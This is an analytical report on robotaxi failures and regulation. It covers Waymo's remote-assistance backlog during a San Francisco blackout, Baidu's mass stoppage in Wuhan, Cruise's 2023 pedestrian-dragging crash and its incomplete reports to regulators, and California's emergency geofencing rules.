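The city could reach the cars only through Waymo. Its staff called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the Department of Emergency Management. But Mayor Daniel Lurie reached the company's leadership "pretty immediately", Carroll said. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes a text he sent to Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine from reaching an active fire on Grant Avenue. He kept sending locations for three hours.

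An emergency service can't base its plans on the mayor's contacts. Each of those messages also had to pass from a crew on the street through the emergency centre, the mayor and an executive before it reached someone who could do something about the car.

Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its responses on the hotline. That suggests the two services shared staff or systems, in which case firefighters' calls were competing with requests from the cars they were calling about. A hotline for stuck cars is busiest when many cars are stuck, so it needs capacity that the cars' own requests cannot use up. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the fire department, told the hearing that even remote operators sometimes cannot move a car, and crews then have to move it themselves.

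How often crews had to move cars in December is disputed. Carroll said the city's responders had become "default roadside assistance". Waymo told KQED that its own roadside staff and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that it knew of two that first responders had moved. SFCTA also says responders moved at least two. The unanswered calls and blocked crews therefore support Carroll's complaint better than the number of cars crews had to move does.

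Waymo could withdraw the whole fleet, and eventually did. It paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response, said its protocol is to get passengers to their destinations, so it did not immediately cancel trips in progress. PG&E's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. The duty to passengers is a fair reason to finish a trip, but it doesn't apply to an empty car. The city could not order an earlier withdrawal because it cannot regulate robotaxi companies, as Supervisor Bilal Mahmood complained. State agencies hold most of that authority.

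Waymo has since updated its cars' software to supply information about regional outages, so that the cars cross dark junctions more decisively. It has also trained its hotline staff further, set up a triage system for urgent problems and made it easier to add staff during a major incident. At the hearing, Cooper could not give the number of extra staff, and he would not commit Waymo to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" notices into its software, which the city's agencies had recommended. He accepted "full responsibility for the communication gaps", which is narrower than accepting responsibility for the blocked streets.

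### How a queue can hold most of a fleet still

Waymo has not published how many requests its staff received that evening, but a simplified example can show how such a backlog works. Suppose 70 assistants each clear two requests a minute, and each of 800 cars needs an answer after every two minutes of driving.

1. The assistants clear 70 × 2 = 140 requests a minute.
2. If all 800 cars were moving, they would send 400 requests a minute, so a queue forms.
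3. A car in the queue is standing still and sends no new requests. The queue therefore stops growing once the moving cars send only 140 requests a minute.
4. Each moving car sends one request every two minutes, so 280 cars can be moving at a time. The other 520 stand still.

Assistants are dealing with 70 of those 520 cars, and the other 450 are waiting. Each car drives for two minutes and then stands for about 3.7 minutes (520 ÷ 140). If the cars' requests are spread evenly at the start, about 480 cars will be standing within five minutes.

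With no queue, each car would drive for two minutes and then spend half a minute getting an answer, so at 140 answers a minute the same staff could serve 140 × 2.5 = 350 cars. Of those, 280 would be moving. The same number move in a fleet of 800, so the extra 450 cars only add to the obstruction.

| Change to the example | Cars moving | Cars standing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 280 | 520 |
| 140 assistants instead of 70 | 560 | 240 |
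| One request per ten minutes of driving | 762 | 38 |
| 450 cars withdrawn | 280 | 70 |

If its staff were this overloaded, Waymo would therefore have lost little by withdrawing cars early. A company that waits to see whether the power comes back leaves hundreds of cars on the street, where they cannot complete trips at a normal pace anyway.

The example assumes a much heavier load than the average on 20 December. At 140 answers a minute, 70 assistants could handle 7,000 requests in 50 minutes. Waymo's cars made their 7,000 crossings over a period of hours, so the assistants would have had enough time overall even if every crossing had needed one confirmation. The real backlog probably came from a short peak, slower answers, repeated requests or assistants who were busy with cars in other cities.

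Poor management of the queue could also have contributed. Soon after the outage, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that weak systems for sorting and assigning requests could produce longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An assistant who answers the car at the back of such a line achieves nothing, because the car still cannot move and may have to send another request. In the example, if one answer in three went to a blocked car, only about 187 cars would be moving. Waymo's later decision to introduce triage gives Smith's suggestion some support.

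### The Fourth of July

San Francisco's next large robotaxi jam, which was unrelated to dark signals, followed the fireworks on 4 July 2026. The show drew more than 100,000 people to the city. Afterwards, several robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes and some reportedly ran out of charge, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. Tow trucks and the city's shuttle buses were stuck in the same traffic, so the tow trucks took hours to reach the robotaxis.

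Unlike a car that is waiting for advice, a car with a flat battery cannot carry out an instruction from anyone, whether an assistant, the dispatcher or a firefighter in the driver's seat. The dispatcher has the best chance to prevent this hours earlier, when choosing which cars to send towards a crowd. A battery reserve that is ample for a normal evening may not be enough to run the car's computers and sensors through a long jam and then get it to a charger.

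Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary to ask for tighter rules. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) quotes his letter, which cites reports that "public safety manual overrides did not work as designed". If those reports are accurate, firefighters could no longer get in and move the car, as they had in December. In its statement to ABC7 San Francisco, Waymo mentioned its record at large events and its work with city agencies.

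The letter blamed much of the disruption on Waymo's cars and on gaps in state oversight. Failures in the city transport agency's own bus service that night also contributed, and the agency apologised for them. In October, the agency barred robotaxis, but not human-driven taxis, from the northern waterfront during the daytime hours of Fleet Week. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that such a ban can work for a while but is not a permanent solution, because a hospital technician still has to get to work during a major event.

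### The halt in Wuhan

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, its largest deployment. Late on 31 March, at least 100 of them stopped in the middle of roads and could not move, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, which relays a Reuters report. The doors still opened, but some passengers did not want to step out into heavy traffic and called the police.

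*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a retrospective published on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, gives a slightly lower count of 80 to 100 cars. It reports that they stopped on main roads, including Wuhan's second and third ring roads, and that there were several collisions in which drivers behind could not avoid a stopped car. Some passengers spent nearly two hours on an elevated road. They got no effective help from the emergency button or the telephone on the rear screen, and traffic police eventually got them out.

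The police announced the next day that a "system failure" had caused the stoppage, but they didn't say which system had failed. 凤凰网 reported, without naming a source, that the cars had lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal risk response of stopping where they were. Baidu had not commented on the cause when The Straits Times published *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* in April.

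The lost connection is a plausible explanation because it would account for so many cars stopping at about the same time on different roads, and perhaps for the useless emergency buttons. It does not explain why only about a tenth of the fleet stopped, though the other cars may have been parked or off duty, or the fault may have affected only part of the platform. The lost connection could also have been a symptom of another failure. Baidu's records would probably settle the matter.

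If 凤凰网 is right, the cars were designed to need a working connection to drive. The cloud platform could then stop every car that depended on it, and a fault could do so without anyone giving an order. By Waymo's account, one of its cars would have driven on to a suitable place to pull over, perhaps off the ring road.

### Why a safe stop for one car can be dangerous for a hundred

SAE International defines the minimal risk condition for a single vehicle. When one car stops in a lane, the stop is acceptable largely because the traffic behind can usually pass it, a parallel street is open, and a technician is free to come. If a hundred cars stop together, they may block the next lane and the parallel street too, and technicians have a hundred cars to reach. The ADS in each car may have assessed its own position correctly, but it did not account for the others stopping at the same time.

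Suppose a company has ten tow trucks that each take half an hour to clear a car. One stopped car blocks the road for half an hour, but a hundred take five hours to clear, or longer if the jam slows the trucks, as it did on 4 July. Police officers and ambulance crews run short in much the same way.

Chinese media drew a similar conclusion from Wuhan, according to *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026), a column in a South Korean newspaper. The technology site 36Kr and other outlets argue that a safety stop may be the correct response for an individual car, but that dozens of simultaneous stops create a new hazard for the city's traffic.

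That argument understates the danger of the Wuhan stops. Other drivers ran into the cars, and a car standing in an active lane of an urban ring road is in danger even if it is the only one. SAE International's definition accepts a stop in lane, and Smith has pressed for four years for it to include a minimum standard. He would class a system as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label.

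The Waymo cars that stood in San Francisco's junctions for minutes come close to that second description. But Level 3 is an awkward label for them, because it requires somebody who can take over the driving, and Waymo's remote assistants cannot. Smith's test is more useful as a requirement than as a way to classify cars. A company should be able to state where its cars will wait when nobody answers their requests for help, and a regulator can check on the road whether they wait there.

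### More staff, standing permissions or local decisions

Hiring more assistants is the simplest remedy for an overloaded queue. In the example, 160 would be enough to clear it if requests arrived evenly. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that its compiler describes as not authoritative, lists Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles. Since 30 October 2026, these have required one remote safety officer per car by default, or one for every three cars with approval. At the looser ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people on duty, about 14 times as many as it has. The comparison is inexact, because safety officers supervise cars continuously while Waymo's assistants wait for requests, but it shows how costly it would be to rely on staff alone.

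A company could instead call in extra people when demand rises. Jain told the hearing that Waymo has systems for this, but they did not prevent the backlog in December. Waymo's assistants have to pass a test for each type of request, so the company can't recruit new ones in an evening. Extra staff also can't help a car that has lost its connection.

People on the street can help such a car. Shanghai's rules require a company to send someone to an immobilised driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. That is realistic for one car, but a hundred stopped cars would need dozens of people already nearby. The hearing in San Francisco touched on using couriers from food delivery companies such as DoorDash to assist stalled robotaxis. A courier on a bicycle could get through a jam that stops a tow truck, but could do only simple jobs.

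A standing permission would reduce the number of requests. Instead of answering thousands of them separately, the company could send one message letting every car in a defined area treat dark signals as four-way stops without asking, until a set time. In the example, the queue disappears with the existing 70 assistants if each car drives for a little over five minutes between requests instead of two. Waymo's update after the outage seems to work similarly, since it gives the ADS context to cross with less hesitation.

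A mistake in a standing permission, however, affects the whole fleet. When an assistant wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin, one Waymo car drove past it, but the same mistake in a fleet-wide permission would send every car past. Conditions also vary within a blackout. Police officers directed traffic by hand at some of San Francisco's dark junctions, where a car that treated the junction as a four-way stop could have ignored an officer's signal. A permission therefore needs exceptions as well as a boundary, and an expiry time in case the connection fails before the company can withdraw it.

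Letting the ADS decide locally is the only one of these remedies that works without a connection. But some cars request help because their own evidence is inconclusive, and removing the check doesn't improve that evidence. Waymo's 7,000 crossings are encouraging but weak evidence that cars could cross without help, because the company has not disclosed how many followed a confirmation.

It also has not disclosed how often an assistant's answer changed what a car did. If assistants almost always agreed with the ADS, the checks added delay but little safety. If they corrected it once in a hundred crossings, 7,000 crossings without checks would include about 70 mistakes. Some might only hold up traffic, but others could put a car in front of a lorry.

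If its fallback can do more than brake, the ADS could also turn away from the junction or wait in a side street, out of the traffic. But if a hundred cars all pull into the nearest side street, they will block it. As on Battleview Drive, only the dispatcher can foresee this, so local decisions work best when somebody also limits the number of cars in the area. For the same reason, Smith criticizes remote assistance that treats each car as independent. He and Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover times when communications are lost or when assistants and retrieval crews are overwhelmed.

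In San Francisco, withdrawing the cars early and having a standing permission in place would probably have helped more than doubling the staff would have. Neither measure would have helped much in Wuhan if the cars had lost their connection, because the company could not have sent them new instructions and the software already in them would have had to be good enough.

### China's permit freeze and the new safety standard

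In April 2026, three Chinese agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, called a meeting with officials from cities that had robotaxis or pilot schemes. The agencies asked local governments to review their arrangements and strengthen monitoring. Regulators also stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles, so companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or move into new cities. This account comes from anonymous sources in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. The agencies did not reply to Bloomberg's questions.

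The freeze limited growth more than the existing danger. Baidu had to suspend its service in Wuhan during the investigation, but its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said they were operating normally elsewhere. If their cars had a similar weakness, only the local reviews might have found it. Regulators had imposed the same kind of freeze in late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs. That freeze lasted several months.

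The 2026 freeze seems to have ended in July. San Vicente (2026) reported on 23 July, in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, that authorisations were in force again after several months of suspension. Apollo Go's status in Wuhan was less clear. 凤凰网 reported on 9 July that most of the cars were still under covers in remote car parks, while 김 wrote six days later that Baidu was resuming service in stages. Both reports could be right if the restart was small.

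China's more lasting response is GB 44721-2026, a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Work on it began in 2025, before the Wuhan stoppage, and it reached the draft-for-approval stage on 16 June 2026. 凤凰网 reports a clause directly relevant to Wuhan: when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the ADS must carry out a reasonable control strategy using its onboard system, and may not leave the problem to remote staff.

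The authorities issued the final standard on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a recommended standard from 2024. The ministry's announcement, published in 内蒙古新闻网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), mentions requirements for triggering and carrying out minimal risk strategies, but not lost connections. TechNode reports that the final text is public and covers remote assistance. The clause has therefore probably survived in some form, but the only evidence for its wording is one press account of the draft.

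Read literally, that wording might not have prevented the Wuhan stoppage. If 凤凰网's account of the cause is correct, the cars lost their connection and their onboard software stopped them without remote help. Whether this complies depends on what counts as a "reasonable" strategy. The requirement that the ADS drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human should help settle that, since no such driver would stop in the middle of a ring road because a phone had lost its signal. Inspectors would have to apply that comparison to how a car stops as well as how it drives.

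Inspectors will review the manufacturer's safety management and safety file, and independent laboratories will then test the ADS on tracks, on roads and in simulation. A laboratory can cut one car's connection on a track and see where it stops, but it would need to simulate the whole fleet or closely examine the company's emergency plans to learn what happens when a hundred cars stop at once on one road. The ministry's announcement does not mention simultaneous stops. Global Times lists a Baidu Apollo company among the organisations that drafted the standard, alongside 18 vehicle manufacturers. Technical standards need that kind of expertise, but others would learn more from Baidu's experience in Wuhan if the company published its own explanation of the failure.

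A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, summarised in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, would also change who is responsible for such failures. The manufacturer or importer would be responsible for a traffic violation committed while the ADS was active, unless it could prove that the ADS was unrelated to the violation. Authorities could order a manufacturer to suspend the use of a risky system. The legislature published the draft for comment in August 2026 and has not enacted it.

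Courts already have a more modest power under guidance that the Supreme People's Court issued on 7 September 2026. They can make manufacturers, operators and others who hold driving data produce complete records when these are needed to establish the cause of a crash. A driver who ran into a halted Apollo Go car in Wuhan might be able to find out this way whether the car had lost its connection, and how long before the collision.

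## Cruise in October 2023: an overseer that depended on the company's account

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023, about two years before the blackout in San Francisco, taking the company's entire robotaxi fleet out of driverless service. Cruise was based in San Francisco, and General Motors owned about 79% of it. On 2 October, one of Cruise's cars had run over a pedestrian and then dragged her about 20 feet. DMV officials met the company the next morning and left without realising that the car had dragged her.

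Most of the detail comes from the company's side. In January 2024, Cruise (2024) filed a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with the state utilities commission, along with a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. But the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and did not interview the regulators.

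### Twelve seconds on Fifth Street

At about 9:29 p.m., a woman was crossing Fifth Street at Market Street against the pedestrian signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph. The impact carried her onto the Nissan's bonnet and roof, then threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent timed the events from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

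| Seconds from contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian; the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
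| 5.8 | It registers a fault and begins an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

The automated driving system (ADS) had tracked the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her. It then recognised her only intermittently, the last time 0.3 seconds before the Cruise vehicle hit her. After that it detected an unidentified object and an occupied space ahead.

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, and that the Cruise car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough, since the Nissan had struck her 2.1 seconds before that. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues instead that the car had several possible ways to avoid the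 first impact, and Exponent's timings partly support this.

What happened next is less disputed. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly from the type of object and partly from where on the car the impact occurred. It treated anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user, so its failure to recognise a person made no difference at this stage. However, it also misjudged the location of the impact, which changed its response. Just before the impact, the lidar could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, and the software placed her at the side of the car. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but for a side collision the software chose the milder response of stopping in the outermost lane.

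The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the ADS rejected the spot and drove on to find another. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) attributes the dragging to the attempt to reach a minimal risk condition, a manoeuvre meant to improve safety. The manoeuvre makes sense for a car with a broken sensor in moving traffic, but only if nobody is underneath.

The ADS never recognized that she was there, although a side camera showed her lower legs throughout. The car stopped because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the ADS treated as a vehicle fault. Colleagues recalled Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, saying that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without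 checking.

### What remote staff saw

Within seconds of a collision, a Cruise car sent a computer-generated recording to the company's remote assistance centre in Arizona. In notes from a later internal interview, one assistant described seeing and hearing the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not question either assistant. Cruise told the DMV on 16 October that an assistant was connected when the car moved off, but that the ADS alone had decided to move. Human input began only after the final stop. At about 9:37 p.m., an assistant spoke through the car to first responders, who wanted the car to stay where it was.

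The car had stood still for about a twentieth of a second, so no remote assistant could have vetoed the second movement. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that a car should wait for remote confirmation before moving after it hits a pedestrian. Cruise's software already had enough information to apply such a rule, since it had registered a collision with something other than a vehicle. The car would then have stayed where it was until an assistant answered. Some cars would block a lane after hitting a traffic cone, but that seems a minor drawback.

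Cruise was also slow to learn what the assistants knew. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* notes that the assistants, who were contractors, seemed to know of the dragging almost at once, while Cruise's crisis team had to work it out the next morning. Nobody at Cruise seems to have interviewed them until 10 October.

### What each agency learned, and when

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues that the car had apparently moved with the woman beneath it, which he had deduced from remote assistance data. More than 100 people joined a 6 a.m. meeting that covered this, and at 6:28 a.m. staff received a 45-second video from nine cameras showing the dragging. Cruise therefore knew about the dragging before it briefed any regulator. Its staff planned to play the video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions.

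| Agency | What Cruise told or showed it on 3 October | When it had the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, the federal safety agency | A summary without the dragging; the video failed before that part | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. |
| California DMV | A summary without the dragging; the two sides dispute what the video showed | 13 October |
| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | The full video, with answers about the second movement | Watched it on 3 October, from 3:30 p.m. |
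| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | A telephone account without the second movement | 19 October |

City officials noticed the movement in the video, asked for repeated showings and questioned Cruise about it. The video could therefore show what had happened if it played properly and people watched it to the end.

At 2:37 p.m., less than an hour after uploading the video to NHTSA, Cruise sent the agency a written report that left out the dragging. NHTSA required the report to describe events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging had drafted it, and a lawyer who did know had suggested changes. In its next report, on 10 October, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It added the car's second movement on 3 November, after General Motors had pressed for it.

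The dispute with the DMV is harder to settle. The DMV stated that the footage it saw on 3 October ended at the car's first stop. Several Cruise employees remembered playing the whole video over a poor connection, but another agreed with the DMV, and a search of Wood's computer was inconclusive. When Cruise showed the DMV a different compilation on 13 October, an official reportedly objected that it wasn't the nine-camera video they had seen before. The objection fits Cruise's claim that it opened the right file, but doesn't establish that officials saw the end. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud when showing the video on 3 October. The DMV's director was in Cruise's offices that morning for a meeting, arranged before the crash, about expanding the fleet.

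The CPUC's analyst swore that Cruise had not offered her the video. The Cruise employee who called her said he had offered it and she had declined, and some internal messages from before the dispute support his account. Cruise's written answer of 19 October described the pullover but again omitted the dragging, which the commission could see only in the accompanying video. In December, the commission accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days and ordered it to explain why it should not be sanctioned.

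### The sanctions and the end of the robotaxi business

The DMV gave two reasons for the suspension. The car's behaviour suggested that others in the fleet could not respond safely to an incident involving a pedestrian, and Cruise's omission had made it harder for the department to assess the danger. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect |
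| 27 October 2023 | Cruise tells NHTSA that it is pausing driverless operations everywhere |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise files a recall covering 950 driving systems |
| 14 December 2023 | Cruise announces a 24% cut in its workforce |
| 2024 | Cruise settles with the CPUC for $112,500 |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA consent order, with a $1.5 million civil penalty |
| 14 November 2024 | Criminal settlement, with a $500,000 fine |
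| 10 December 2024 | General Motors announces that it will stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work |

Before the CPUC settlement, Fortune (2024) put the possible fine at $1.5 million and Cruise's offer at $75,000. The final amount, reported in Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, equals $7,500 for each of the 15 days. *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* (Chapman, 2024) dates NHTSA's announcement of its penalty to 30 September, four days after the date on the order. According to NHTSA, Cruise confirmed as part of that order that it had reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four to add missing details about the ADS, so the omissions were not limited to the October 2023 crash.

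Cruise reached a criminal settlement on 14 November, according to *GM self-driving unit Cruise admits to submitting false report* (Shepardson, 2024). It was a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off on prosecuting a charge while the company meets certain conditions. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), the charge was that Cruise gave NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility.

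Quinn Emanuel had found no evidence that employees set out to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, misjudgement and an "us versus them" attitude. It had also heard second-hand accounts of employees feeling lucky that the DMV had missed the dragging. Cruise's admission makes the law firm's more generous conclusion difficult to rely on, although the two only partly conflict, because the criminal case concerned the written report to NHTSA and much of the firm's finding concerned the meetings. A company may also accept a charge to avoid a trial.

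The three financial penalties total about $2.1 million, which is little for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its driverless service and much of its leadership probably hurt Cruise far more. When General Motors withdrew, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. It did not cite the crash, though the crash may have hastened the decision.

### Was the power to suspend any use without the data?

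The events of 3 October support the case for independent access to data. At 12:40 p.m., Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked senior leaders whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix for the fault. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the cars' overall record did not justify it, and the cars ran for another three weeks. On 3 October, the department that could have stopped the cars did not know it had a decision to make.

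Better access would have shortened that period but not eliminated it. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and took another 11 days to act. If it had received the video on 3 October and taken just as long, the suspension would have come on about 14 October. NHTSA had the video within a day of the crash and opened an investigation on 16 October, but it doesn't issue California's permits and couldn't suspend them. A rule requiring Cruise to send the same file to both agencies would have helped more than a second video for either.

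Defenders of the existing regulatory powers can fairly reply that the suspension worked. It ended driverless service in California immediately, and within ten days Cruise had paused operations elsewhere and filed a recall. The accompanying software update would have kept the car still on 2 October. Because the DMV could withhold the permit, it could also demand evidence it had no means of collecting itself. It refused to consider reinstatement until Cruise had explained the cause, demonstrated its changes and accounted for the missing information.

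The regulator can use that leverage only once it suspects something. The DMV said it learned of the second movement from another government agency. This crash left plenty of other evidence, including a trail of blood, bystanders' videos and firefighters who had lifted the car off the woman. If a car had hit a cardboard box and pulled away blindly, it would have shown the same fault but left none of that evidence, and the company might have been the only one to know. Without independent data, the power to suspend still has some use, but it is far less likely to prevent the first serious injury.

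Police could have secured some of the evidence that night by impounding the car. Instead, they let Cruise take it back to its own premises in exchange for a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. Impounding the car would not have told them everything, because video can show that the car moved, but explaining why takes the collision software's records, the map and somebody who understands both. Even Exponent relied on Cruise for its data and could not guarantee that the data were complete.

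### Privacy, trade secrets and later reporting duties

Cruise had legitimate reasons to control who saw the footage. It showed a badly injured woman, and some staff feared that the city's transport agency would leak it to the press. The published version of Exponent's analysis also omits many passages, including much of the section on the car's response after the collision, to protect confidential business information. These concerns justify limiting publication, but they are weak reasons to keep a crash record from the agency that licensed the car.

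A permanent feed from every car would be harder to justify, because it would give the state an archive of the movements of passengers and passers-by. Access triggered by a crash would be much narrower, and the DMV's request of 10 October is a reasonable model. It covered nine camera views, from 60 seconds before the impact until police told the remote assistant to disable the car. If companies had to send such footage, unedited and in confidence, to every agency with authority over the car, together with the software's classification of the collision, regulators would depend much less on what company staff chose to mention. They would still depend on the company's recording equipment, but inspectors could test that in advance.

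It seems unwise for an overseer to rely on a company's candour. Luu, who summarised Quinn Emanuel's report, thinks the conduct the report condemns is normal at technology companies, and probably more open than at most large ones. If he is right, other companies that enter the business may behave the same way.

NHTSA's order later required Cruise to submit a plan for better reporting and to meet the agency quarterly for two years, with an optional third, according to Products Liability Law Reporter. The criminal settlement added a safety compliance programme and annual reports to prosecutors over three years. These terms applied only to Cruise. In 2025, NHTSA gave all companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. The extra time may produce fuller first reports, but it would not have prevented Cruise's omission, which the company repeated in the report it filed eight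 days after the crash.

Cruise had filed no narrative collision report with the California DMV. It understood that form to apply only to cars on testing permits, and this car had a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. Under that interpretation, a company owed the DMV less information about a crash once its cars had moved beyond testing. California rewrote its reporting and sanction rules in 2026, and Britain has made it a crime to give false or misleading safety information about an automated vehicle.

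## California: emergency orders and citations for driverless fleets

Since 1 July 2026, emergency services in California have been able to order a robotaxi company to keep its cars away from an incident, and the company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes. The rule comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), which became law in September 2024. Before the rule took effect, during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, the mayor had to text Waymo's chief executive about individual cars.

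The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced the detailed rules on 28 April 2026. They are in two articles of the state's regulations, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Deployment means any operation outside a testing programme, including paid robotaxi rides. The rules also allow heavy driverless lorries on California's roads, but the emergency orders apply only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds.

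### One order, from the street to the fleet

If a fire captain finds a gas leak and wants robotaxis off the surrounding streets for two hours, she can send each company an emergency geofencing message. A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that limits where a vehicle may go. Police officers and emergency dispatchers can also send these messages, and the rules don't limit senders to these groups. The leak qualifies as an emergency because it is sudden and unexpected and requires immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services.

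| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the area and how long to keep it clear | The official | None |
| Send the message to each manufacturer | The official | None |
| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid the area | The manufacturer | Two minutes from receipt |
| Leave the area or drive around it | Each car's ADS | None |
| Keep the restriction in place | The manufacturer | Until the time the official gave, or a later one if she extends it |

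The order restricts cars outside the area, which may still go anywhere else, but it is closer to a command for cars inside, which have to leave. In both cases the official instructs the manufacturer, and the automated driving system (ADS) still decides how to carry out each manoeuvre.

A two-minute delay before the manufacturer issues a direction will usually matter little. If 30 robotaxis an hour normally drive into the area, only one more will arrive in that time. The captain may take longer than that to write the message and send it to several companies, and a car caught in traffic may take longer still to get out. But a car averaging 20 mph covers more than a kilometre in two minutes, so it could enter a small area and leave again before the manufacturer had issued any direction.

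A fire department must also enrol before it can use the system. Once the department gives notice that it wants to send messages, a manufacturer has 30 business days (about six weeks) to supply the necessary information.

### Two minutes to issue the direction

Press accounts differ on what must happen within the two minutes. In California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, officials direct a fleet to "leave or avoid the area within two minutes", which sounds like a deadline for clearing the street. Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs* reports that cars must leave immediately. The confusion is understandable because California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a two-minute limit for directing the fleet and also says that any car already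 inside the area "must exit".

The regulation requires the manufacturer to "issue direction" to its fleet within two minutes but sets no deadline for the cars to leave. A company that sends the direction after 100 seconds therefore complies, even if one of its cars takes another ten minutes to get out. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* confirms this. Commenters had objected that the draft rules went further than the statute, and the DMV agreed and adopted the statute's wording.

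The DMV may have had the authority to be stricter, because the May 2024 text of the bill allows it to add requirements it considers necessary for safe operation, in consultation with the California Highway Patrol. But a fixed deadline for clearing the area could do harm if it led cars to drive over a hose or push through a crowd. It would be more useful to require the manufacturer to tell the official, at the end of the two minutes, which cars are still inside and why. The manufacturer should already have most of that information, because the rules require it to monitor each driverless car's status continuously.

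### Checking the sender and drawing the boundary

The rules allow officials to use "commonly available communication methods", which could include email, text message or phone call. This makes the system cheap for a small fire department to join, but also makes forgery easier than with the cryptographic signatures Reichwein proposed for his halt device.

Neither article specifies how to verify who sent a message. A manufacturer could issue passwords or register telephone numbers during the 30-day enrolment, when it has to provide whatever officials need to begin sending messages. It must also certify that its vehicles meet current industry standards for defending against false control commands. It is unclear whether a forged email to the control room counts as a false control command, though it could move more cars than an attack on a single vehicle.

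Any check has to fit within the same two minutes, which start when the message arrives. The right amount of checking probably depends on the size of the area. Obeying a false order for one block would lose a company a few fares, but obeying one for half of San Francisco could send hundreds of cars onto the surrounding streets and cause the kind of jam the law is meant to prevent. A company could therefore obey small orders first and verify them afterwards, but telephone the dispatch centre before acting on a very large one.

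The manufacturer then has to turn the official's description of the place into an area on a map. The official may give a street address, an intersection, coordinates or any other reasonable description. An address alone doesn't show how far the restricted area extends. If one company avoids everything within 50 metres of it and another everything within 200 metres, the second company's area is 16 times as large. If an official in a hurry leaves out "Street" or "Avenue", the manufacturer may even restrict another part of the city.

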